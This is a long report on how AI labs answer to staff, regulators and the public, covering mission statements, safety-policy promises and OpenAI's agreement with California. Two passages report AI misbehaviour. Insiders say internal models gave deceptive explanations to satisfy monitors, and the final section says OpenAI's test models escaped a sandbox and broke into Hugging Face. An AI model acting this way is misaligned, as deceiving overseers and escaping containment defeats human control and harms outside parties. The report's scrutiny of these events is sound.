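# How AI labs answer to their staff and the public, and what to make of anonymous criticism from inside

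## What does it mean for an AI lab to be accountable, and to whom?

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, software that answers questions, writes text and computer code, and carries out long tasks with little supervision. The largest Western labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk started. Several say they have a purpose beyond profit. Anthropic, for instance, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

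A company with a purpose like that makes a promise to people who neither own it nor buy from it. Those people have few ways to check whether the company keeps its promise. Much of what they do know comes from employees, some of whom have criticised their labs in public, many of them anonymously.

### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a single person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament or a court. Bovens wanted something researchers could check for, whereas in everyday speech "accountable" is a term of praise, close to "responsible" or "well run".

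Suppose a lab's own tests show that a new model could help people break into computer systems, and the lab releases it anyway. The lab, as the actor, gives an account of what the tests showed and why it went ahead. A regulator, as the forum, asks for the raw results and the names of those who approved the release, then decides whether the safeguards were good enough. If it decides they were not, the lab may pay a fine, withdraw the model or just get bad publicity. Bovens counts informal consequences like bad publicity as well as formal ones.

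A lab that publishes a long safety report but takes no questions on it is transparent but not accountable. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, because a forum needs information before it can judge anything. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reach the same view of AI companies in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They conclude that disclosure is the basis for accountability, but somebody still has to verify what the companies disclose.

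A campaign that Anthropic began in July 2026 comes close to accountability but doesn't quite achieve it. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic asked what troubles people about AI and described addressing those questions as its job. It also promised to report publicly on what it does about them and on where it might fall short, according to The Stable's *Mother Anthropic invites the world to ask hard questions about AI*. The campaign includes an account and questions, but no particular forum has the standing to press for a better answer, and Anthropic can end the exercise whenever it likes.

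Bovens also points out that the forum that passes judgement need not be the one that imposes the consequences. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. Another point is the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of establishing who did what in a large organisation. At an AI lab, researchers, testers, lawyers and executives all contribute to a decision to release a model. Outsiders who cannot see their separate contributions have to hold the whole company or its chief executive to account. Someone who sat in the meetings can often say more exactly who was responsible.

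### The forums

A lab answers to several forums at once, and each sees a different part of it.

| Forum | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Whatever it asks for and executives hand over | Dismiss the chief executive; block a decision |
| Shareholders | Accounts, and the risks that the company lists for investors | Vote, sell their shares, sue |
| Staff | Their own projects and the discussions around them | Object, refuse work, resign, tell someone else |
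| Regulators | What a statute or a voluntary agreement entitles them to | Investigate; fine or restrict the company where the law allows |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties bring or that a judge orders them to produce | Award damages; order a change in conduct |
| Press | Published documents, and what sources tell reporters | Put questions to the company; publish |
| Public | What labs, governments and the press publish | Stop using the product, protest, vote |

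These powers are uneven in practice. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, but only about 6% of the company trades freely, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so investors who buy on the exchange can hold only a small part of it. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must give to buyers of new shares, lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*. This warning informs shareholders, but it also protects the company, because a shareholder who has read it can hardly claim surprise later.

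Governments can change what a lab does without passing a law. In 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT 5.6 over security concerns, according to *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati. The article also described growing confusion in the industry about the government's wish to review models before release. But a request like this gives the public no stated standard for judging either the government or the lab.

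The forums also want different things, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic must persuade Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models pose no unacceptable risk. Delaying a release may reassure a regulator but alarm an investor, so satisfying one forum does not show that a lab would satisfy another.

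### Why insiders matter

Every forum in the table except the board and the staff depends heavily on what the lab chooses to disclose. The most important facts are private: the results of internal tests, the abilities of unreleased models, and the lab's reasons for going ahead.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model, which it called Model 2, that showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Its staff were using the model heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic put it in a report, and they have no way to count any models that go unreported.

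OpenAI's handling of its Astra model, in the same weeks, shows how much of the judging happens inside the company. OpenAI slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its preparedness framework, which sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous. It was rewriting that framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and that it would release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. OpenAI may well have decided correctly, but it wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it, and chose what to do next.

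The gap between what a company knows and what it tells the public can last for decades. Bommasani and colleagues cite the oil industry, where researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly presented such projections as speculative. The parallel is imperfect, since AI labs publicise many of their products' risks, but the example shows that commercial pressure can keep sound internal research from the people it concerns.

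Law often reinforces the secrecy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026), a law-review article first published some years earlier, argues that trade-secret protection shields software from courts and the people it harms, and that protecting whistleblowers is one way to counter this. One of its examples is Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, who told the press how the firm had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. He risked a lawsuit for breaking his nondisclosure agreement, and federal inquiries followed his disclosures.

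Wylie gave forums the information they lacked, but did not judge anyone or impose consequences. Insiders usually play this part in an accountability relation. Most known cases in other industries also involve insiders. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% were employees of the organisation they reported, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The lists contain famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, so the figures cannot show how often an insider's complaint turns out to be right.

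### Breaches of law, dangers and disagreements

People use "whistleblowing" for at least three kinds of speech. An employee may report that the company broke the law, for example by giving investors false figures. An employee may report a danger that no law prohibits, such as the use of a model that has learned to hide its reasoning from the people who monitor it. Or an employee may criticise the company's direction by arguing that it should not build more powerful models at all or that it has put revenue ahead of its mission.

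Much of what worries staff at AI labs falls outside the first category. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following the procedure in its own safety policy, which may be plainly risky but legal. That was the situation in June 2025, and whistleblower laws passed since then, including California's, close part of the gap. Current and former lab employees had complained in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary protections dealt with illegal acts, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

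Each kind of claim also needs a different test. An investigator can compare an alleged breach with the text of a statute. Checking a reported danger requires technical evidence, such as test records or a repeat of the experiment. Criticism of a company's direction rests partly on values and forecasts, so two people with complete access to the same files may still disagree.

A single news story can contain more than one kind of criticism. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their strongest unreleased models were too powerful to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the claims. One claim, that the most advanced internal systems produced deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors, is a report of danger that someone with access could check. Another,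 that training should stop, is a view about direction, and other insiders in the same story thought the problem fixable. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, which is a prediction about other people's motives. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it may hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its own releases.

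The categories can overlap. If a listed company knew of a serious danger and misled investors about it, an employee who reported the danger would also be reporting a possible breach of securities law. Employees may not know which kind of report they are making until a lawyer has looked at it.

### What a critic may lose: pay in shares

Staff at AI labs receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company. *Questions Employees Should Ask About Stock Awards*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, explains the two common forms. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed exercise price, so its holder gains when the market price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee shares at no cost. Both normally vest, meaning the employee comes to own them in stages over months or years if the employee stays.

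Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and its staff held options with an average exercise price of $2.91, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. At those prices, an employee with options on 10,000 shares would have a gain of about $801,000 before tax. At the end of September 2026, paper gains on all the options totaled $119 billion. About $73 billion of that had vested, and staff had to stay at the company to earn the remaining $46 billion.

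The company's roughly 5,300 workers held an average of about $44 million each in equity of all kinds, though early hires hold far more than recent ones. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that about 5,100 staff had more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra, which counted only vested equity and assumed a lower company value, put the number at roughly 2,800 current and former employees.

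Staff also need time to turn their shares into cash. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the company's first results. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that after that, most of them must set the number, price and date of each sale well in advance. At a private company, staff usually need the company's cooperation to sell at all.

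An employee who resigns in protest or is dismissed therefore ordinarily gives up any unvested equity. Vested equity is safer, but how safe depends on the contract. William Saunders, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in February 2024, had signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, to keep the right to sell his shares. OpenAI later told him that it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he told TIME he still believed that an interview might cost him vested equity worth millions of dollars (*Two Former OpenAI Employees On the Need for Whistleblower Protections*, 2024).

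Equity also affects employees who never get into a dispute. Someone with most of their savings in the company's shares loses money if a colleague's criticism lowers the price. But an employee who has already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to leave, and a stock-market listing puts many employees in that position at once.

### Anonymous, confidential and verified sources

With so much at stake, many critics withhold their names, and they do it in ways that deserve different amounts of trust.

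- An anonymous source is unknown even to the recipient: a board member finds an unsigned letter about a skipped safety test.
- A confidential source is known to the recipient, who keeps the name from others: a researcher meets a reporter, who checks her identity and quotes "an employee".
- A source with verified anonymity has had someone confirm that they belong to the organisation, without publication of the name: a lawyer inspects an engineer's employment contract and vouches in public only that the engineer works at the lab.

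These labels describe a source's relation to a particular recipient. A researcher whose name a reporter knows but keeps confidential is anonymous to the reporter's readers, who have to rely on the newspaper's checks. Legislators also cannot question someone known only to a journalist. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reported that, after the Axios story, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees.

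Published documents often leave unclear whether anyone verified an anonymous critic's identity. Six of the thirteen signatures on the Right to Warn letter read "Anonymous", four with "currently OpenAI" and two with "formerly OpenAI". The letter doesn't state whether anyone checked. Unless an organiser did, readers have only the signatories' word that they ever worked there.

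## What have the labs promised the public, and could anyone tell if they broke the promise?

Employees who criticise a lab often accuse it of abandoning its own promises. Those promises range from one-sentence missions to long safety policies, and outsiders can check some far more easily than others.

### The stated missions

OpenAI's mission has the best-documented history, because its nonprofit must describe its purpose each year in a tax return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording for the tax years 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI's goal was to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity", without any need to make money. OpenAI then revised the text five times.

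| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Dropped its wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; now meant to build safe AI itself, where before it wanted to help the world do so |
| 2022 | Added "safely", so that its AI "safely benefits humanity" |
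| 2024 | Cut everything down to one aim: to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Press coverage of the 2024 version of OpenAI's mission statement, which became public in November 2025, focused on the word "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, is right on the main point, that the 2024 text does not mention safety at all. She also reports that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing, but the filings she reproduces show it only for 2022 and 2023, though all the ones before that mention "safe AI technology". They also show six versions, which means the statement changed five times, not six.

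Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, was the first to notice the deletion. In The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, he connected it with OpenAI becoming a business increasingly focused on profit. Gioino quotes his worry that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if their organisation's mission leaves it out. OpenAI said the words had changed to serve the same goal.

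The record partly supports OpenAI. The sentence in its tax return was almost the same as one in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In the Charter, however, a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" came straight after it. The 2024 cuts also removed two phrases that attracted less notice. They dropped "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and the aim of distributing AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible, which had at least given a rough standard for who should gain.

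The other labs state their purposes just as briefly. Anthropic's 2021 incorporation papers referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", but its legal purpose now refers to the "long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Before Google merged it with another research group in 2023, DeepMind talked of "solving intelligence" to advance science and benefit humanity. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, superintelligence being AI that far outperforms people. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, the company said its goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe".

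Meta's aim is mostly about access to a product. An outsider could count the people who have it but couldn't easily tell whether they are better off. xAI's goal includes no promise to benefit anyone, so a critic who thinks the company harms the public cannot accuse it of betraying that goal.

### What "benefit all of humanity" leaves open

OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition helps a reader judge whether AGI has arrived, but not whether it has benefited all of humanity.

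Whether OpenAI's AGI benefits people depends on whether they compare it with a world that has no AGI, one that gets it ten years later, or one in which a less careful company builds it first. A lab that expects the worst of its competitors can count almost any outcome short of disaster as an improvement. OpenAI gave itself another way to claim success by saying it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome.

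It is also unclear whether "all of humanity" means every person or humanity as a whole. Suppose AI raises average incomes by a tenth but leaves one worker in twenty permanently poorer. Humanity as a whole would have gained but hundreds of millions of people would have lost, so the lab would have kept its promise only under the second reading.

Nobody has settled on a way to measure whether the promise is being kept, either. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News (*OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026) that tax forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI pursues its charitable mission. He said people look at the money, but whether the product itself serves humanity matters just as much.

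In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive wrote that key decisions about AI need democratic processes and should not be left to the labs alone (Altman, 2026). He did not name a body, a vote or any decision that OpenAI would hand over. He also wrote that OpenAI might at times have to give users less freedom in order to make society more resilient, a trade-off that people will disagree about.

The most serious omission is how much risk is acceptable. A patient with an incurable disease might accept a 1% chance of global catastrophe in return for faster medical research, while a healthy person who has never used AI might find that outrageous. None of the five missions sets a limit that either of them could use to judge whether the lab had gone too far.

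### A five-part test

An outsider can check a promise if it specifies five things: who will do what, by when, how it will be measured, who will check it, and what happens if the lab fails. The last two correspond to the forum and the consequences in Bovens' definition of accountability. A simple way to score a promise is to give each item 2 points if it is clear enough that two informed outsiders would agree on it, 1 if it is partly specified and 0 if it is missing. The scores involve judgement, so small differences mean little.

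OpenAI's mission scores 3 out of 10. It names who will act, but "ensure" doesn't specify an action, and the mission gives no date or measure. It gets one point for checking and one for consequences because, as Willison notes, the IRS can use the stated mission to judge whether a nonprofit deserves its tax exemption.

OpenAI has been more specific about sharing the benefits of AI, but much of what it has published on this commits other people. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes policies for a world with superintelligence. They include taxes on automated labour, trials of a 32-hour working week, and a public wealth fund that would pay returns to American citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). AI companies would pay for part of the fund, but OpenAI did not say how much it would contribute. It called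 the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and Gizmodo criticised their vagueness in the headline *OpenAI Releases Its Vague Vision for Reorganizing Society Around Superintelligence*. OpenAI's own definite offers were small: research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and a series of discussions.

One of OpenAI's proposals is more specific than anything in its own mission. Unemployment payments and wage insurance would rise automatically when measures of job losses from AI reached preset thresholds, and fall again when conditions improved. OpenAI evidently thinks a government can choose a measure and a threshold in advance, even when the future is uncertain.

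The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has promised specific sums. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs the board, announced a $25 billion commitment, with no deadline, to health and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to protect society from AI's risks. Five months later, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) wrote that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. This pledge has a deadline, although "expects" is weaker than "will". The money was also to cover jobs and community programmes, so only part of it counts towards the $25 billion.

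Outsiders can partly track the spending. WTOP News reported that the nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, and it ended the year with assets of about $167 billion, more than any other American charity. The 2025 figures come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpted. The grants amount to less than 0.2% of the $25 billion. That comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI completed its restructuring only in late October and the Foundation's wealth is almost entirely a stake in OpenAI rather than cash.

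Spending rose in 2026. In October the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) listed 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million, so a sceptic could check with any of them. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Whether it has already kept its one-year pledge depends on whether "invest" means approving a grant or paying it. The larger commitment would take 25 years at $1 billion a year, but it has no deadline, so taking 50 years would not break it.

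The safety promise in the comparison comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood before February 2026. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models beyond certain levels of dangerous capability until it had matching safeguards, and to pause if it could not put them in place. The action is clear, and so is the timing, because the safeguards had to come first. The measure was weaker, since some thresholds rested on judgement and Anthropic ran the decisive tests. It promised outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but its own leaders decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The policy set no penalty for breaking the promise.

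| | OpenAI's mission | Foundation's $25 billion | Foundation's $1 billion | Anthropic's pause promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will do what | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| By when | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Measured how | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checked by whom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With what consequence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

All four do badly on checking and consequences. The Foundation's tax filings show what it spent, for example, but it is nobody's job to rule on whether it kept its pledges.

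A promise to share benefits can be much easier to check. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford, proposed that AI companies bind themselves, before they have the money, to give away a set share of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's total economic output. If world output is $120 trillion, that threshold is $1.2 trillion. A company that had agreed to give away 20% of any profit above it, and earned $1.7 trillion in a year, would owe 20% of $500 billion, or $100 billion. Accountants can check the profit, and a court can enforce the contract.

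The clause has weaknesses. No company may ever make such profits, and one that came close could move them to a subsidiary outside the agreement. The clause also sets how much a company gives but doesn't ensure that the money does any good. Still, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote a precise promise without having to predict the future, because a company owes the money only if it makes those profits.

### How well have labs kept their promises?

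In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including on outside testing and the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above half. Scores were lowest for protecting weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

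Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero in that study may still have protected its weights. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but if a company promises the public better security and then discloses nothing about it, the public cannot tell whether it kept the promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the promises themselves. A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out how a lab will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six others had promised at the summit to publish one but had not done so.

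The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible. Two researchers gave the first scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary provision, and two more reviewed them all. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". This is reasonable because a company that says it "may consider" a pause hasn't broken its word if it never pauses.

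The median score was 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. So these documents don't fill the gap in the missions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. It may be fairer to compare AI companies with each other. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Most labs could therefore promise a good deal more by copying provisions that other labs have already adopted.

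The rankings are less reliable than the general finding. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The evaluation covers what companies wrote, so a careful lab can score below a careless one if its document is less detailed.

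Outsiders can occasionally check whether a lab kept its promise. xAI committed to sharing its model evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August, no longer included them. The missing model card was easy to spot because xAI had promised something people could see. The thresholds show that a company can remove a measure before the promise becomes binding, a weakness the five-part test does not catch.

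California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A law like this could encourage labs to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up the promise that scores highest in the table above. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. Some of these were unilateral commitments in the old policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. One recommendation is that developers whose models reach certain capabilities should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance"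 the recommendations, but it no longer promises to follow them if its competitors do not.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. A pause by one company might then leave the world less safe. The argument is plausible, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors and on none of them slowing down in response. Outsiders cannot easily check either condition.

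Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

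That defence answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but a promise to pause matters most when competitors are racing ahead, since a lab loses little by pausing at other times. If the promise lapses just when competitors are racing ahead, it protected the public much less than it seemed to. Stelling and colleagues, who had scored the policy before the change, warned more generally that standards can weaken across the industry when companies measure their risks against those of competitors.

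Anthropic replaced the promise with a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules on external review, and kept some measures that it commits to on its own. On the five-part test, the new policy has more on measuring and checking than the old one, and less on what Anthropic must do when the results are bad. If an outside reviewer finds that a model is too dangerous, Anthropic can agree, publish the finding and still continue.

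The policy also keeps changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic dates each version and publishes a changelog, so a patient reader can find out what changed. That is better than revising a policy without any record or explanation, as some companies do. But a reader who relied on the policy in March might not know by July which parts still applied.

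### The case for vague promises

The labs have a serious argument for keeping some promises flexible. Altman says the only way to deal with a very unpredictable future is to be ready to change position. His example is GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The company was nervous about releasing its weights because it did not know how they would affect society, and Altman now considers that worry misplaced. If OpenAI had promised never to release a model that capable, it would have had to keep a rule that didn't protect anyone.

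In 2016 OpenAI wanted to share its plans and capabilities with everyone. By 2018 it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less. Publishing less also served its commercial interests, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious. But if a model could help someone create a dangerous pathogen, keeping the original promise in full would be reckless.

These examples count against promises that fix an action permanently, but much less against conditional promises, in which a lab says what it will do if a particular thing happens. OpenAI made one in the Charter itself, where it promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

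The clause is unusually concrete about the future, but it would be hard to enforce. OpenAI did not say who would estimate the other project's chances or decide whether it was safety-conscious enough. In his 2026 principles, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects on safety problems before going further. He does not mention the old clause or say whether it still applies, although he promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* and concluded that AGI now concerns the company less than it once did.

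In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, Rob Bensinger (2022) relayed a request from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They praised OpenAI for publishing its plan for making AI safe, though they disagreed with it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. Yudkowsky's impression at the time was that neither company had a plan. He offered no inside evidence, and a commenter on the post doubted that the companies had done so little strategic thinking.

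They wanted written plans because writing one forces an organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions and see what has to change when new information arrives. A plan could be useful in this way even if events didn't follow it. It could include different steps for different outcomes, and labs could keep some details vague, such as technical insights that would help others build more powerful systems. Bensinger wanted plans to be much more concrete than a promise to build AGI and then be careful with it.

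The February change might have surprised fewer people if Anthropic's policy had included two plans from the start, one in case the other leading labs accepted similar limits and one in case they refused, with equal prominence for both. Anthropic would have had the same freedom to respond to its competitors, and the public would have had a more accurate idea of what the company was promising.

A broad mission is still useful, because directors need room for judgement when they face a choice nobody foresaw, and a mission full of numbers would soon be out of date. But the labs could fill most of the gaps in their promises with little need to predict technology. OpenAI's Foundation could set a date for its $25 billion and say whether it will count grants when it approves them or when it pays them. A lab could promise to publish its test results before every release and to give a month's notice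 of any change to its safety policy, with reasons. It could keep both promises however fast AI progressed.

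## Who outside the company can make a lab answer for its promises?

The labs rarely say who will enforce their promises, so outsiders have to rely on the law. Charity law, company law and securities law each apply to some of the labs, and California and the European Union have also passed AI laws. OpenAI is the most exposed to legal action because it began as a charity.

### State attorneys general

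An attorney general, the chief legal officer of an American state, supervises charities on the public's behalf. A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous to sue for themselves. OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware and based it in California, so the attorneys general of both states could challenge its plans to restructure.

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In April 2025 a coalition of critics called Not For Private Gain, which included former OpenAI employees among its signatories, sent an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The coalition argued that the nonprofit's control was what legally tied OpenAI to its mission. Earlier that month, a group of nonprofits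 and labour leaders had petitioned California. OpenAI dismissed that petition as full of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), but by then it had dropped the plan. On 5 May it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The letter may have helped, but only the attorneys general could credibly threaten to go to court on the public's behalf.

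In October 2025 both states agreed not to object to a revised plan. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The Foundation also received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters (2025).

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the conditions and rests on the attorney general's duty under state law to protect charitable assets. The most unusual condition is that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can approve or reject these decisions, and can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

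OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at OpenAI's expense. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. The agreement sets no fines, so if OpenAI broke a condition, the state would probably have to ask the court to order compliance.

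Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has appeared since. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony in a review of OpenAI's first ten months under the agreement and called it encouraging, though Kolter did not explain when or why the committee had made the requests. A campaign website, *OpenAI Report Card*, made a similar check in the autumn. Both groups opposed the restructuring, but much of what they found is easy to verify.

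| What OpenAI agreed to | What outsiders knew by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | OpenAI had not published how it interprets "safety and security" |
| The safety committee can delay or halt a release | Two formal requests for delay, according to its chair |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline |
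| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign of staff assigned to oversight |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | The first report fell due around the end of October |

OpenAI has met the condition on directors, but nine of the Foundation's eleven still sit on the company's board too, so they have to supervise decisions they helped make.

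An incident in summer 2026 raised the question of whether the safety condition works. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some 700 AI agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

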